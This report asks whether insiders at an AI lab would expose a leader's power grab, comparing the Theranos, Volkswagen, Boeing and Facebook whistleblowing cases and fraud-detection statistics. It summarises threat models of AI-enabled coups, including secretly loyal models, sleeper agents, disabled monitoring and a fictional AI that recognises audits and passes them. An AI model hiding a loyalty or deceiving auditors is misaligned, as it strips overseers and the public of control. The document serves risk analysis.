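# Would insiders expose a power grab at an AI lab? Where the corporate-fraud cases help and where they mislead

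## What an AI lab power grab would be, and what exposing it requires

Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses its wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. Several well-known corporate scandals were exposed partly by whistleblowers. At Theranos, an American start-up that promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, two laboratory employees told regulators and a newspaper that the technology was unreliable. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the US securities regulator and the *Wall Street Journal*. People who worry about frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) often find these cases reassuring. They reason that if a lab's leaders tried to use its systems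 to seize power, someone on the staff would expose them too.

This report treats corporate-fraud cases as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. No AI lab is known to have attempted a power grab, so the fraud cases have to serve instead, and they are informative only where they resemble a power grab. A scheme counts as exposed if people outside the lab learn of it from an insider, whether through an official complaint, a leak or a public resignation.

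### What counts as a power grab

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how a small group, or a single person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, possibly an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. In a power grab by an AI lab, the lab's own leaders use its systems to gain control over a state or society and escape the usual checks on that control, such as courts, elections and legislatures. Davidson and colleagues add that whoever took over a state that leads the world in AI might go on to control the rest of the world.

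They have in mind an AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning strategy and persuading people, which was beyond the systems available when they wrote in April 2025. In a footnote they say that the person who seizes power most plausibly starts out wanting much more moderate amounts of power. The motive could be personal glory, ideology, or a belief that the world will face catastrophe if somebody else gets there first. So in the early months there might be no conspiracy for an employee to discover.

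One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues name is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom can stall, refuse or talk. AI systems that do those jobs and obey one person remove that need. The worry is greatest in the armed forces, because very small groups have succeeded in coups. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But AI could replace people early inside the labs themselves. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that hundreds of people were involved in developing a model such as GPT-5, and that they might notice and report tampering. Once obedient AI systems do the research, one person at the top can order the tampering without any other human taking part.

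Another risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users or owner. A chief executive could order the lab's AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into its successors, and so on until loyal systems ran in ministries and weapons. Researchers have demonstrated the basic idea with "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was still crude and easy to detect, and took so much technical work that other staff would notice. They expect automated research to remove the need for that human work. They are less sure whether the deception will stay easy to detect, because detection will improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the lab or too little access to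 its training data. Not every system would need the loyalty. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson argued that 10% would be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against this kind of tampering, singles out executives as insiders who warrant particular scrutiny, because a sudden jump in capability could expose them to unprecedented temptation.

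The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Rising costs and faster progress at the frontier could leave one or two leading labs, and very few people within a lab could have access to its strongest models. Most staff would face restrictions for safety and security reasons, but a chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored version, citing productivity. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if a lab could run hundreds of millions of expert-level copies, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power would have the equivalent of a million capable people working out how to seize power. The three factors reinforce one another, since exclusive access makes it easier to plant secret loyalties, and a loyal AI workforce provides the labour to plant them.

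### Open seizure and slow accumulation

Coups can be abrupt or slow. In a military coup, as Davidson described it on the AXRP podcast, officers seize a few key buildings and announce that they have won, and the rest of the army goes along because everyone believes everyone else already has. Power changes hands at an identifiable moment. In an executive coup, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists over many years. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, though there is no agreed date when it stopped being a democracy.

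A lab's power grab could follow either pattern, or start as the slow kind and end as the abrupt kind. Davidson and colleagues sketch a company that automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and builds a vast base of factories and robots. An employee would see a very successful business until the chief executive responded to a government attempt to break up the monopoly by ordering the robots to build an army of small drones.

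In the slow version, no one ever gives such an order. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the head of a fictional lab called OpenBrain makes its models secretly loyal to him in August 2027. What follows looks like ordinary politics. The lab cites competition with China as it lobbies Washington to merge its rivals' computing power into one national project. Its AI writes the chief executive's speeches and nudges social media in his favour. A friendly president appoints him special adviser, and he ends up controlling an elected government from behind the scenes.

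Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that anyone would need to plant anything. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that elections could continue while a small group of oligarchs set foreign policy and shaped what voters read, and that people might struggle to tell normal corruption from a permanent shift of power. Some of this worry is mainstream. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed about 350 experts on the future of AI, one of their top concerns was that labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

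Much of the slow version happens in public, through lobbying, contracts and appointments, so an insider who reported it would be offering an interpretation more than revealing a secret. Planting a secret loyalty is the exception. It is done by particular people on a particular day, and it is the closest equivalent in these scenarios to forging a set of accounts.

### How likely the people who study it think it is

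The published probabilities are opinions. The AI Futures team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems don't seize control themselves. Their guesses would be higher if a small group counted as well as a lone executive. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, but that includes coups by presidents and generals.

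Nobody has a track record of forecasting events of this kind, and the tenfold spread in estimates within a single team suggests that the numbers are poorly constrained. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told CNN that anyone who puts probabilities on AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He was talking about AI wiping out humanity, but his remark applies at least as well to estimates of a power grab. The people offering these numbers also chose to work on the risk, presumably because they already thought it serious. AI Futures Project itself gives reasons to think the danger is avoidable. A sufficiently worried government could prevent it, and a chief executive would have to trust that the AI was loyal to him, since a system exploiting him would look the same from outside.

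### Five steps from secret to consequence

For an insider to stop a scheme by exposing it, they have to see the facts, understand what they mean, decide to speak, and convince an outsider. Other people then have to act in time.

Whether insiders see wrongdoing depends on what they have access to. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, got into the accounting system and found entries in which managers had booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investment. In the AI Futures scenario, the chief executive plots with an AI assistant that keeps no logs, then has monitoring switched off while copies of the assistant do the work, so hardly any human can see what is happening.

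A person can have a piece of the evidence without understanding what it means. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron and an accountant by training, realized in 2001 that the firm was hiding losses behind deals backed by its own shares, and warned the chairman that it might implode. By contrast, the OpenBrain employees who give their boss the last permissions he needs don't understand what they are helping him do. He tells them he is running a confidential investigation into spies, which is plausible because the company has just discovered some.

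An insider who notices a power grab must also decide to speak. Tyler Shultz, one of the two Theranos employees, talked to a reporter even though he had signed a confidentiality agreement and his grandfather sat on the company's board. AI Futures Project also describes a variant in which the executive makes the AI loyal to him fairly openly, through the document that sets out how it should behave. Some staff notice but keep quiet because they are loyal to him or feel they have no power to intervene.

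The best-known accuser who failed to convince anyone was an outsider, Harry Markopolos. An analyst at a competing firm, he spent years telling the US securities regulator that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, but the regulator failed to uncover it before the fund collapsed in 2008. OpenBrain's rivals also fail to convince officials. They suspect a hidden loyalty and win the right to audit, but the AI recognises the tests and passes them. Officials then attribute the complaints to conspiracy thinking and envy, and some of the rivals really are envious, which makes the complaints easier to dismiss.

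Last, somebody with power has to act before it is too late. The securities regulator sued WorldCom the day after the company admitted its accounts were false. Investors lost heavily, but nobody doubted that the courts and the police would still do their jobs. In the AI Futures story, the President sets up an oversight committee and strips the chief executive of his special access, but by then the loyalty is already built into the model that the committee believes it controls.

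Exposure requires all five steps to go well, so their chances multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did, all five go well about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the chance for one step drops to 10% and the others stay at 80%, the figure falls to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the possibility that several insiders may each try, so the number of people who know also matters. Still, a fraud in which all five steps went well can be a poor guide to a scheme in which one of them is close to impossible.

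### Six differences to test

A power grab would differ from a typical corporate fraud in at least six ways that might make some step toward exposure more or less likely.

1. Fraud has victims an employee can often picture, such as a patient with a wrong test result. A power grab would wrong a whole population, most of whom would feel the effects later.
2. Large frauds tend to run for years. OpenBrain's chief executive goes from a first worry to a nearly unassailable position between July and August 2027.
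3. Fraud is a crime. Lobbying is legal, and Davidson and colleagues note that some steps towards a coup, including the insertion of secret loyalties, may not technically be illegal, which bears on whether the law would protect anyone who reported them.
4. Lab leaders could present the scheme as part of a mission. The fictional chief executive founded his company to cure cancer and fix the climate, and he sincerely believes the government would misuse what he has built.
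5. The rewards for going along could be far larger. Hadshar expects enormous returns to capital, enough to buy off many people who might otherwise resist, and lab employees often own a share of their company.
6. A fraudster, however rich, faces a state stronger than he is. The leaders of a successful power grab would control the state that was supposed to investigate them.

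## The Theranos, Volkswagen, Boeing and Facebook cases

Staff at all four companies objected while the conduct was going on. At Theranos and Facebook, insiders took what they knew to the press. At Volkswagen and Boeing, the objections stayed inside the company. An on-road emissions test exposed Volkswagen, and a plane crash exposed Boeing.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, but prosecutors dated her fraud on investors from 2010. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), in April 2010 she emailed the pharmacy chain Walgreens three reports, which she described as drug companies' independent assessments of her blood-testing device. Theranos had written them, and Holmes had added the companies' logos. Probably very few employees knew. For the next three years the deception consisted mostly of claims to investors and retailers,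 which the company's chemists had little reason to see.

That changed in September 2013, when Theranos began testing patients in Walgreens shops without having validated any test on its own device. Several scientists resigned before the launch because the company was about to use unreliable machines on patients. Holmes replied that she had made a promise to Walgreens and didn't have much choice. The launch went ahead without some of the people who had objected most.

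Erika Cheung worked in the Theranos laboratory from October 2013 to April 2014, running patient samples on the Edison, the only Theranos device ever used to test patients. Quality-control checks failed at alarming rates, and the company was quietly running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Tyler Shultz took similar worries directly to Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director from April 2013, raised his with Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, and concluded that they cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". He kept evidence, considered how best to reveal it, and resigned in November 2014. In its account of the trials, the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld both executives' convictions, also reports that Holmes and Balwani heard the laboratory's concerns at the time and dismissed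 them or shifted the blame.

All three eventually talked to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. By May 2015 Balwani had identified them, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. Shultz had written to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name in 2014. Cheung wrote to the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), in September 2015. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that month and found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The *Journal* published its article on 15 October. At trial Holmes conceded that the inspectors had confirmed what Cheung and Shultz told her in early 2014.

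The financial side took longer. KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company, Pay $500K*, a digest of press coverage, says the SEC began investigating after the *Journal* article. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) records that the agency brought charges in March 2018 and that Holmes gave up majority voting control of the company.

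### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's deception began in 2006, when its engineers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell. So they wrote software that recognised the official emissions test by its published driving pattern and switched the car into a clean mode during the test. On the road, the car could emit up to 40 times the legal limit. James Liang, an engineer in the diesel department, admitted helping to design this "defeat device", according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*.

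Many people at Volkswagen understood what the software was for. When the company pleaded guilty, it agreed a statement of facts with the Justice Department that describes several internal objections. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was pure test-cheating and could "absolutely not" go into the American cars in that form. That autumn junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, raised the matter with a more senior manager, who told them in November to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In July 2012 engineers explained the software to two other senior managers, because they suspected that cars stuck in test mode were wearing out their exhaust systems. Each manager told them to destroy the document they had brought. Engineers then developed a more precise version that checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Some staff raised concerns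 again, asked for approval, and got it in April 2013.

None of this reached a regulator. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, reported the emissions they had measured from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the official test. The researchers had no informant. For the next year and a half, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, employees gave regulators test results and presentations that attributed the excess pollution to innocent technical faults.

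The Californian regulator kept testing Volkswagen's cars itself and asking narrower questions, and American regulators threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 managers approved a script for the next day's meeting that concealed the software. One employee ignored the script and told the Californians that the cars treated emissions differently on the test bench and on the road. A manager formally admitted this on 3 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency made it public on 18 September. The case covered about half a million American cars, and the software was reportedly in 11 million worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

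That employee was the closest to a whistleblower in the case, and spoke when regulators had nearly cornered the company. In the same weeks, a company lawyer hinted to engineers that they should tidy up their files before an order to preserve evidence took effect. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents.

### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of one sensor, although the plane carried two. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, traces the plane from its certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 8 March 2017 to two crashes that killed 346 people. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor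 set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019.

Boeing had warnings about MCAS by 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Employees also questioned the system's reliance on a single sensor, but Boeing dismissed their concerns, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that the concerns never reached the FAA. It also quotes the aviation journalist Christine Negroni, who says MCAS came up half a million times in emails and other internal documents.

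Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that assembled the plane, went further than most. In the summer of 2018 he urged his superiors to halt the production line, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and the board. He testified to Congress in December 2019. But his warnings were about exhausted workers and rushed assembly, not MCAS.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed, and pilots were angry that they hadn't heard of it before. The planes kept flying until the second crash. The House Committee opened an inquiry within days of that crash, and many whistleblowers then contacted it.

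Democratic staff wrote the Committee's report and were arguing for tighter regulation, but they blamed faulty technical assumptions, secretive management and weak oversight rather than a plot. They also complained that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the rules.

### Facebook

Frances Haugen had no single hidden act to expose. She told senators that she had joined Facebook because she thought it could bring out the best in people (Haugen 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). She started in June 2019, working on misinformation around elections and politics. By December 2020, when the company broke up the team she worked with, she was talking to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. She left in May 2021, the *Journal* began its series in September, and she testified to the Senate on 5 October.

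The documents Haugen had copied contained Facebook's own research into the harm its products did, which she contrasted with what its executives told the public. She testified that many of the documents were on internal platforms open to every employee, according to the press report *Whistleblower to Senate*. Facebook replied that she had repeatedly admitted to not working on the subjects she was testifying about, and she agreed that she had never worked directly on children's issues. This may weaken her as an expert witness, but it is rather encouraging evidence about what AI lab staff would do, since she didn't need to be present when decisions were made. However, tens of thousands of colleagues could also have read the same research and leaked it, and for years nobody did so on that scale.

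Her disclosures led to hearings and lawsuits, but Mark Zuckerberg still runs the company.

### Two clocks

The exposure lag, the time from the start of a scheme to its becoming public, can be long because people don't know about the scheme or because they know and don't tell. Separating the two requires also measuring how long the person who eventually disclosed the conduct knew about it before telling someone outside.

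| Case | Conduct began | Public learned | Exposure lag | From discloser learning to telling an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | April 2010 (doctored reports); September 2013 (patient tests) | October 2015 | 5½ years; about 2 years | Shultz: months (state regulator), about a year (press). Cheung: 19 months at most (press). Rosendorff: 25 months at most (press) |
| Volkswagen | May 2006 | September 2015 | 9 years 4 months | No date in the agreed facts for the employee who ignored the script. Engineers who objected in 2006 did not tell regulators |
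| Boeing | 2012 (simulator warning); March 2017 (certification) | November 2018 | About 6 years; 20 months | No insider exposed MCAS before the first crash |
| Facebook | January 2018 (new ranking of posts) | September 2021 | 3 years 8 months | Haugen: 18 months at most |

Several of these dates are uncertain. Nobody recorded when Cheung, Rosendorff or Haugen first understood what was wrong, so their delays are counted from when they started the job and are upper limits. For Theranos, the second interval ends in May 2015, by which time Balwani had identified Carreyrou's sources. Facebook's starting date is the most debatable. It is set at January 2018, when the company began to favour posts that drew comments and reactions, but one could defend a date several years earlier or later. Facebook's own researchers later warned that the change rewarded outrage.

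For nine years, Volkswagen engineers who understood the software well enough to object to it kept objecting to their bosses but stayed silent outside the company. Facebook is a milder case of the same silence, because any employee could read the research. Boeing's problem was slow to come out partly because few people understood it. Many employees handled some piece of MCAS, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that even the chief project engineer approved it without fully understanding it. Both causes delayed exposure at Theranos, one after the other. Until September 2013, hardly anyone outside the top of the company could see the fraud. Once the laboratory was handling patients' blood, ordinary staff could see it within weeks, but the story still took two years to come out.

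These delays look very long compared with the roughly two months in the AI Futures scenario. Cheung, Rosendorff and Haugen may all have taken more than a year to go to the press, and Carreyrou then took most of 2015 to publish the Theranos story. The insiders spent some of that time trying to fix things internally, which someone who suspected a coup might skip. An employee could also post a warning online in an afternoon. Still, Shultz is the only person in these cases who clearly contacted an outsider within months, and his letter to New York State did not expose Theranos.

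### Whether staff could picture the victims

One supposed difference between fraud and a power grab is that fraud has victims whom staff can picture. This was true at Theranos, where the scientists who resigned before the launch were thinking about real patients and Cheung handled patients' blood every day. One woman's results indicated that she was about to miscarry, though her baby was healthy, and another woman was wrongly told that she had HIV. The staff probably didn't know these patients' names, but they knew that each sample came from a person who would act on the result.

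A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, who had put in hundreds of millions of dollars, but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Rosendorff and Cheung had little contact with wealthy investors, and prosecutors said their complaints were about patients and unreliable tests. If Theranos had lied only about its revenue, the laboratory staff might never have had a reason to call a reporter.

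Volkswagen's victims were harder to imagine. The software slightly harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust, and it also harmed car owners who had paid for a "clean diesel" and mostly didn't know they had lost anything. At Boeing, the future victims were passengers in a crash that might never happen. After the crashes, they were known people with grieving relatives. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, described his nightmares to Congress. More whistleblowers also came forward, but by then they could talk to a congressional inquiry, so seeing the victims may not have been what prompted them.

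I expect sympathy for victims to do less to motivate insiders to expose a power grab than it did at Theranos, but four cases give only weak support for that. Haugen is the main counterexample. She spoke for children she had never worked with, and in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021) she told a House subcommittee that Facebook's products threatened democracy and national security, which is close to the harm a power grab would do. She gave up a well-paid technology job and risked a lawsuit largely on behalf of the public. But the Volkswagen engineers, whose victims were just as diffuse, did not report the cheating outside the company.

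### Mission, secrecy and well-connected directors

Theranos staff, like those at AI labs, believed in a mission, worked in separate teams and answered to people with friends in government. Holmes and Balwani promised to transform medicine, with the slogan "one tiny drop changes everything". Belief in that mission didn't stop Cheung, Shultz or Rosendorff from speaking out. It may have helped, because a machine that gives people false results obviously betrays a medical mission. But an AI lab leader who took power to prevent a catastrophe could claim to be carrying out the mission. To object, a believer would have to reject the leader's reasoning as well as the conduct.

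Knowledge at Theranos was also divided. Witnesses at trial each supplied a part. The corporate controller knew the company had no revenue in 2012 and 2013, an employee who worked on the military projects knew that no soldier in battle had been treated with the device, and the laboratory staff knew about the failed checks. Holmes admitted that "ultimately all roads" led to her. Visiting investors watched a Theranos device that appeared to analyse their blood. It was running a program that did nothing, and staff tested some of the samples on another company's machine.

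Keeping staff apart did not protect Holmes, because each part of the fraud was damning by itself. Cheung did not need to see the accounts to know that the Edison didn't work. In a power grab, an engineer who turns off some monitoring, a lawyer who drafts a government contract and a researcher who adjusts training data might each see an ordinary task, and only someone who put the tasks together would see the scheme. Boeing is the better precedent for that situation, and its staff did not piece the problem together for the public in time.

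The Theranos board included General James Mattis, who had overseen American military operations in the Middle East until March 2013, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state and Tyler's grandfather. They lent the company credibility, but they did not control the laboratory inspectors or the courts, and Mattis later testified for the prosecution. Connections like these make an accusation harder to believe, but a lab leader close to controlling the government could also stop the inspection.

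### Volkswagen as the closest match

Theranos resembles an AI lab in its culture, and Facebook resembles the slow accumulation of power. Volkswagen is the closest match for a power grab that depends on a secret loyalty. Its engineers built software that detected emissions tests and kept emissions low until the test ended. A model with a hidden loyalty would have to conceal it during testing in much the same way. The engineers knew the software was wrong and said so, but senior managers ordered them to continue, and they went on to improve it.

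The Volkswagen case weakens the hope that insiders at an AI lab would talk. Volkswagen's engineers had no reason to fear that their employer would take over the state, and they could have called an independent regulator that was eager to listen. Yet it was a measurement outside the company's control that exposed the deception. Anyone with suitable equipment could buy or borrow a Volkswagen and test it on the road. Outside auditors of an AI system may not have that freedom, and the defeat device was simple compared with a disposition spread through a neural network.

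An engineer at Volkswagen could excuse the air pollution as one more compromise in a competitive industry, but people might find it much harder to excuse a plan to seize power. Volkswagen's engineers also needed each other's help, while a lab leader who could use AI to do the research might need almost nobody's. That could leave fewer potential whistleblowers, but it would also leave fewer colleagues to persuade a doubter that everyone does it.

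### Why four cases cannot give a rate

These cases are of little help in estimating the exposure rate, the chance per year that one informed insider (a person who knows enough to reveal the scheme) does reveal it. At Volkswagen, 40 or so employees later deleted files. If all of them had known about the software since May 2006, there was one disclosure in about 370 person-years of knowledge (40 × 9.3), or roughly 0.3% per person per year. The deletions are some evidence that employees feared prosecution, but they don't establish how many knew about the software. If only ten people knew throughout, the same disclosure gives about 1%. The estimate is zero if the disclosure, a confession to regulators who were about to refuse approval, doesn't count as whistleblowing.

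We also know about these cases only because they were exposed. Suppose that out of 100 frauds, insiders expose ten, outsiders discover another ten, and 80 stay hidden. A list of known scandals would suggest that insiders expose half of all frauds, when they expose only a tenth. Larger samples of detected frauds give better evidence about who tends to find them, but they also leave out the hidden ones. Volkswagen's fraud and its engineers' objections might have stayed hidden if nobody had tested the emissions of its diesel cars on the road.

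## Statistics on how corporate fraud is detected

### Who brings large frauds to light

Employees account for about one in six of the cases in which someone other than a company's own management brings a large American fraud to light. This figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009 manuscript, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). The paper starts with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. American law firms sue almost automatically when bad news sinks a share price, so few important frauds would be missing from such a list. The paper keeps only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and excludes suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, because such suits are often frivolous. Some further exclusions leave 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly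 all ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so these are alleged frauds, and some may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

For each case, the study used about 800 news articles to identify who set off the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This wasn't always the person the press called the whistleblower. The study credits Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins. By the same rule, credit for Volkswagen would go to the West Virginia researchers rather than to the employee who ignored the script. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates the study chose, which suggests that the news usually broke then.

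In 64 of the 216 cases the company's managers or board revealed the problem themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 break down as follows. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
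| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees account for only 12% of cases if the 64 that management revealed are included. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a journalist or short seller may have had a secret tip from an employee, and it was not always possible to tell.

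Short sellers, analysts and auditors all work from accounts and share prices. An AI system with a secret loyalty wouldn't necessarily leave a trace in either, so some of the people who catch ordinary frauds might miss a power grab. That makes insiders more important, though it doesn't make them more likely to speak up.

### Access, money and the price of speaking

Dyck and colleagues also tested why some kinds of people are more likely than others to reveal a fraud. Access to inside information raised the chance by about 15 percentage points, and a financial reward raised it by 23. The effect of access disappeared once they weighted the cases by size. They infer that the difficulty of finding information is a significant barrier only in smaller frauds, because the biggest ones justify the effort. This is mildly encouraging for a power grab, where the stakes are very high, but outsiders' searching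 helps only if there is evidence outside the company to find.

The evidence on whether financial rewards encourage whistleblowing comes mostly from healthcare, much of which the government pays for. Under the False Claims Act, an American who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Frivolous suits were less common in healthcare, which suggests that the rewards didn't simply attract bad claims. Regulation and flatter management structures didn't explain the gap either. Three of the reward cases had already settled, for $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Someone who exposed a plot to control the government would usually have no recovered money to share.

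Of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities cut. More than a third of all the employees who spoke stayed anonymous. Those who spoke were also the people for whom speaking looked most worthwhile, so the average insider could expect worse. Stronger job protection didn't obviously help. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it, the share of cases exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, although the data cover only about two years after the Act.

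About 35% of the named employees may have come forward partly to avoid legal liability for the fraud. An employee who helped with one lawful step in a power grab would have nothing comparable to fear from staying quiet. (Whether a stake in the company buys silence is a separate matter, which studies of stock options address more directly.)

### Frauds that nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Roughly a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal they had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for similar frauds. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so it fell on frauds that were already under way.

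The method assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the new scrutiny uncovered all of it. On those assumptions, the rate of revealed fraud among Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud, and comparing it with the rate elsewhere gives the share that normally comes to light:

share caught = (revealed frauds per other company) ÷ (revealed frauds per former Andersen client)

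The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. Auditors helped reveal 21 of them. The published ratio of about 0.29 implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 at the other companies (0.58%). Seven cases is very few, but the study also counted 168 companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, and that measure gave a ratio of 0.34. Its best estimate from the two measures together is that a third of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It concludes that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

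The assumption that scrutiny found every fraud is surely too strong, but relaxing it only means that more stayed hidden. It would be a more serious problem if Andersen's clients had been unusually prone to fraud, but a comparison with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 found no sign of that. A repeat of the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, found no significant difference. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to reveal in those years.

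Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose about 4% of large frauds, if a third of frauds surface and employees reveal 12% of those. This estimate is rough because the studies cover slightly different sets of cases, and counting secret tips would raise it. Even if the figure were twice as high, the large majority of frauds would still end without an employee exposing them.

### Tips and the twelve-month median

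The figures for smaller frauds look more encouraging. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employee tips therefore exposed more than a fifth of the frauds. The typical fraud lasted 12 months. A third ended within six months and only 5% lasted more than five years, according to accounting firm Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026).

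However, most of these cases are thefts from an employer. In the previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*, 89% of cases involved the theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, and only 5% involved false financial statements. When an employer is the victim of theft, it usually wants to hear about it. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, the typical fraud lasted 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 18 months at those without one, though organisations with hotlines may be better run in other ways. A hotline is much less useful when the suspect is the chief executive, as at Theranos.

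The selection problem also affects the 12-month figure, because only detected frauds have a known duration. Suppose ten frauds begin on the same day. Five come to light after a year, and the other five never do. Investigators would correctly report a median of 12 months, even though half the frauds were never caught. The median therefore can't predict when a new scheme will be discovered.

### A simple model of exposure

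The chance of exposure should depend on how many people know and for how long. Suppose that each informed insider has the same chance per year, h, of revealing the scheme, that this chance never changes, and that nobody's decision affects anybody else's. Divide the T years of the scheme into n short intervals. One insider stays silent through one interval with probability 1 − hT/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − hT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−hT) as the intervals shrink. For all N insiders to stay silent, this has to happen N times over, with probability exp(−hNT). The probability P that at least one of them reveals the scheme is therefore:

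P = 1 − exp(−hNT)

N and T appear only as a product, the number of person-years of knowledge, so ten people who know for a year are as likely to expose a plot as one person who knows for ten years.

The table shows this calculation for three values of h. The middle value, 2%, is purely illustrative and means that about one in 50 informed insiders speaks up each year.

| Who knows, and for how long | Person-years | h = 0.3% | h = 2% | h = 14% |
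|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 5 years | 250 | 53% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10 people, 6 months | 5 | 1.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 people, 6 months | 500 | 78% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

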